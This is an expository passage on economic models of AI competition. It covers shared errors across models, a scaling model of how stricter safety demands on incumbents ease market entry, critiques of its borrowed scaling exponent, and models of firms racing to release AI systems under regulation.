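Chen's results for the smaller pool of 15 models allow a rough comparison with the 2023 theory. On a hard test, the best model was wrong 15% of the time and all the models failed together 3.0% of the time. On an easier mix of tests, the figures were 7.7% and 3.3%. The gap between the two rates, which measures the value of variety, was 12 percentage points on the hard test and 4.4 on the easier mix, as expected if variety matters less when models are more accurate. But the two joint failure rates are too close to tell apart, and the tests used different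 questions. A proper test would keep the questions the same and track the joint failure rate as each provider released better models.

Better models can make up for even a large loss of variety. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms hired the best applicants when they all used recent models, although those models shared more errors than a random selection of models did.

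None of these studies shows that competition causes the shared errors. Similar training data and methods could produce them even if companies ignored their rivals. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) investigates how to train several accurate predictors on one dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same input, which could help if the errors come from similar training. But if the 2023 model is right, companies would also need a reason to use such predictors, because each would win more users by giving the common answer.

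## A scaling model of safety demands and market entry

In the 2022 and 2023 models, companies compete only on how well they serve users. The 2024 paper adds pressure to be safe, which Jagadeesan and colleagues assume is stronger for the incumbent than for the entrant.

### How a company trades performance for safety

Every query in the model has two target answers, one that performs best and one that is safest. If a user asks for dangerous information, for example, the most helpful answer provides it and the safest answer is a refusal. Each company starts with a set of unlabeled queries, labels a share α of them with the performance answer and the rest with the safety answer, then trains one model on the whole set.

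Each company trains its model with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights (regularization). The company also chooses the strength of this penalty. Its performance loss is the average squared distance between its model's answers and the performance answers, and its safety violation is the average squared distance between its model's answers and the safety answers. Each company minimizes its performance loss while keeping its safety violation within its safety threshold. All users then choose the company with the lower performance loss.

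With unlimited data and no penalty, the trained model gives a weighted average of the two answers, with weight α on performance and 1 − α on safety. If L* is the average squared distance between the two target answers, which measures how much the objectives conflict, then

performance loss = (1 − α)² · L*

safety violation = α² · L*

Suppose L* is 1 and the incumbent's safety threshold is 0.81. The incumbent can then label at most 90% of its data for performance, which leaves it with a performance loss of 0.01 no matter how much data it collects.

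An entrant with no safety threshold can label all its data for performance. If we ignore constants, its loss with N data points is N^(−ν), where ν is the scaling exponent. It catches up with the incumbent when

N = ((1 − α)² · L*)^(−1/ν)

where α is the incumbent's share. With an exponent of 0.34, the entrant needs about 760,000 data points to match an incumbent that has infinitely many. If a looser threshold lets the incumbent raise α to 0.95, its loss falls to 0.0025 and the entrant needs about 45 million. Entry also becomes harder as the two objectives come closer together. If they don't conflict at all, the incumbent gives up nothing for safety, and no finite amount of data is enough to match it.

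### The borrowed exponent

Jagadeesan and colleagues take 0.34 from a 2022 study of language models by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. But in that study, 0.34 is the exponent for how error falls as a model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the exponent for data is 0.28.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked that estimate by reconstructing 240 of the study's training runs from a published figure and fitting the same formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and they estimated the data exponent at about 0.37. The table shows how much the choice of estimate affects the example above.

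| Scaling exponent | Entrant's data if α = 0.90 | Entrant's data if α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (the entry paper) | 760,000 | 45 million |
| 0.28 (Hoffmann's data exponent) | 14 million | 2 billion |
| 0.37 (the refitted data exponent) | 290,000 | 13 million |

The entry paper's figure is closer to the refitted exponent than to the original one, so the mistake matters less than it might have. The constants are a bigger problem. In the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the part of a language model's error that depends on data is about 2,085 divided by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) to the power 0.37. Reducing that part to 0.01 would take roughly 350 trillion tokens. The regression model measures error in different units, so this isn't an estimate of what an entrant needs, but it shows why we shouldn't read 760,000 as one either. The theorem establishes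 that the amount of data an entrant needs is finite and how it changes with the safety threshold.

### Why extra data helps the incumbent less and less

A real incumbent has finite data, and mixed labels make it learn more slowly. In terms of performance, the safety labels are wrong answers in the training set. A flexible model with little regularization fits them closely and repeats them on similar queries. Stronger regularization averages them out, but it also removes fine detail that would have improved performance.

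We can see the trade-off by writing k for the number of patterns in the data that the penalty leaves the model free to fit, up to a maximum of N. Ignoring constants, the result that Jagadeesan and colleagues prove then becomes

performance loss = k^(−ν) + (1 − α) · L* · k/N + (1 − α)² · L*

The first term is the error from detail the model hasn't learned, the second is the error from fitting the safety labels too closely, and the third is the loss that remains with unlimited data. Raising k reduces the first term and increases the second.

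If a company labels everything for performance, its loss has only the first term. It can set k equal to N, and its loss falls as N^(−0.34). With mixed labels and a moderate amount of data, the best k makes the first two terms equal, and the loss falls only as N^(−0.25). Once both terms are smaller than the third, more data barely reduces the loss.

The next table applies this to the incumbent with α = 0.9, again with L* = 1, an exponent of 0.34 and an entrant that has no safety threshold.

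| Incumbent's data points | Incumbent's performance loss | Data points the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.017 | 170,000 |
| 7.6 million or more | 0.010 | 760,000 |

When the incumbent has up to about 870 data points, the entrant needs as much data as the incumbent, because lack of data hurts the incumbent more than its safety labels do. Beyond that, the amount the entrant needs grows as the incumbent's data to the power 0.75, so a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data multiplies the entrant's requirement by only about 5.6. The requirement stops growing once the incumbent has about 7.6 million data points.

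The middle power is 1/(ν + 1), so it depends much less on the borrowed exponent ν than the amounts of data do. It would be 0.78 if ν were 0.28, and 0.73 if ν were 0.37.

### When the entrant has a safety threshold too

The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly if it also has to be safe. Suppose the incumbent has unlimited data and α = 0.9, while the entrant can go up to α = 0.95. Even with unlimited data, the entrant's loss would be 0.0025, so it can match the incumbent's loss of 0.01 only if limited data adds no more than 0.0075. It also has mixed labels now, so it learns more slowly. It needs about 12 million data points instead of 760,000.

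If the entrant's threshold allows only α = 0.91, the requirement rises to about 4.8 billion. If the thresholds are equal, the entrant can't match the incumbent with any finite amount.

Jagadeesan and colleagues express the data requirement in terms of D, the gap between the losses the two companies would have with unlimited data. When D is large, the requirement grows as D^(−2.94), so halving the gap multiplies it by about 8. When D is smaller, it grows as D^(−3.94), and halving the gap multiplies it by about 15. They add that the power could be even larger for very small gaps. But by their definitions, this happens only when the scaling exponent is above 1, so it can't happen with an exponent of 0.34.

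In this model, the entrant can enter the market with less data only because it is allowed to be less safe. A regulator who wants newcomers therefore faces a tradeoff between safety and market entry, since bringing the entrant's safety threshold close to the incumbent's removes most of that advantage.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems take the unequal safety thresholds as given and don't explain how they arise or whether they change. This matters for the paper's best-known warning, of a race to the bottom. In the 2024 preprint, Jagadeesan and colleagues wrote that smaller companies exploit their greater freedom, "which leads to a race to the bottom for safety". In the version published in 2025, they wrote that this "may lead" to one. The weaker wording is better supported because the model doesn't include a race. The entrant is less safe than the incumbent, but neither company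 lowers its standards in response to the other.

The 2025 version is also more explicit about the market, stating that all users want the same things and care about safety only as a minimum requirement. If companies could compete on price, a newcomer might enter by selling a weaker model cheaply, but Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the incumbent could offer a cheap model too. They leave open whether a newcomer would survive after entering.

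The scaling model may not apply to some safety goals. If safety means working well for every group of users, and a single AI model can do that perfectly, an incumbent with unlimited data can satisfy the strictest scrutiny and keep all its users. For privacy, or safety on the worst possible queries, the researchers still expect that scrutinizing dominant companies more would help newcomers.

The scaling theorems describe a formula that approximates the regression's error, and Jagadeesan and colleagues don't calculate how far off the approximation might be. They also treat data as the only scarce resource, but a new language-model company needs a great deal of computing power too, which lighter safety demands would not supply.

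### Whether regulators scrutinize large companies more

Jagadeesan and colleagues support the assumption of unequal scrutiny by citing the 2023 US executive order on AI and a California bill, SB 1047, both of which set stricter requirements for models trained with large amounts of computing power. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

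Newer state laws still treat large companies differently. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers of the most advanced models if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. A revenue test fits the entry model better than a computing test. A company with no customers has little revenue, but it may need as much computing power as the incumbent to train a competitive model. In that case, a computing test would apply to both.

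These laws are weaker evidence for the other half of the assumption, that scrutiny reduces the performance of large companies' models. They mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A company can do both without making its model less useful, and then the entrant gains nothing. Any loss of performance would have to come from changes companies make because regulators and the public are watching.

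Jagadeesan and colleagues expect their result to extend to social media, where the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users to do more to find and remove illegal or harmful content. Removing popular but harmful posts could reduce engagement, so this case is closer to the trade-off in the model.

### When companies choose how safe to be

In other economists' models, companies decide how much safety to provide, which makes a race to the bottom possible. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that each choose whether to release an AI system now or test it first.

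As an illustration of their model, suppose there is a 10% chance that both companies' systems share a dangerous flaw. A safe system earns a total of 1 in each of two periods, and a flawed one costs 10 in liability before its owner withdraws it. When both companies are in the market, they divide profits and liability according to market share. A company that waits can run a test that always finds the flaw, but a rival that released first keeps 70% of the market. The expected profits are:

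| What the companies do | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only company 1 releases early | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Both release early | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and earn less than if both had waited. The public then faces a 10% chance of harm that testing would have prevented.

Choi and colleagues find that this outcome is more likely when being first is a greater advantage and when the two systems are more likely to share flaws. Making companies pay more for the harm they cause can align a monopolist's timing with the public interest, but may not be enough when two companies compete. Unreliable tests can cause the opposite problem, where each company waits for the other to release its system and reveal whether it is safe, much as users in the 2022 paper leave exploration to others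 when platforms share data.

The number of competitors matters more in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) that UChicago Harris reported on. It models companies that divide limited resources between safety and speed as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

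When the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they all keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so dropping out offers little protection. If a company could convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals would slow down too. The effect of resources also depends on the number of companies. When there are only a few, giving each company more resources can make the race safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed.

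These models differ on what would happen if stricter rules for incumbents let more companies enter the market. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors make the race more dangerous. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the danger comes partly from the reward for being first. If a latecomer could catch up with less data, that reward would probably shrink, and companies would have less reason to release untested systems. The case for encouraging entry therefore depends on which effect is stronger in the AI industry, which theoretical models can't determine.

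Regulating only some companies can also affect how others behave. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the developer of a general-purpose model, for the specialists who adapt it, or for both. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, the specialists make their own improvements, and the two sides share the revenue. Weak regulation can backfire in this setting. The entry model can't capture such effects because its companies each train their own model and offer it directly to users.

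### If users care about safety

Competition could also reward safety if users prefer safer models. Suppose users judge a company by a weighted average of its performance loss and its safety violation, with a weight of 10% on safety. The entry model's formulas then imply that a company with unlimited data would please users most by labelling 10% of its data for safety, even if nobody forces it to.

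An incumbent whose safety threshold requires α = 0.9 would already be making the model that users like best. An entrant would gain nothing from being allowed to be less safe, and it couldn't match an incumbent with unlimited data. Users would get a safer model, but the barrier to entry would return. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect differences between users to make entry easier, since a newcomer could specialize in a group that values something the incumbent neglects.

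How far users' preferences can replace regulation depends on who is harmed. People have good reason to avoid a model that gives them bad medical advice. But when someone wants help with a cyberattack, the harm falls on other people, so that user has no reason to prefer a model that refuses, and a company competing for their business would lose it by refusing.
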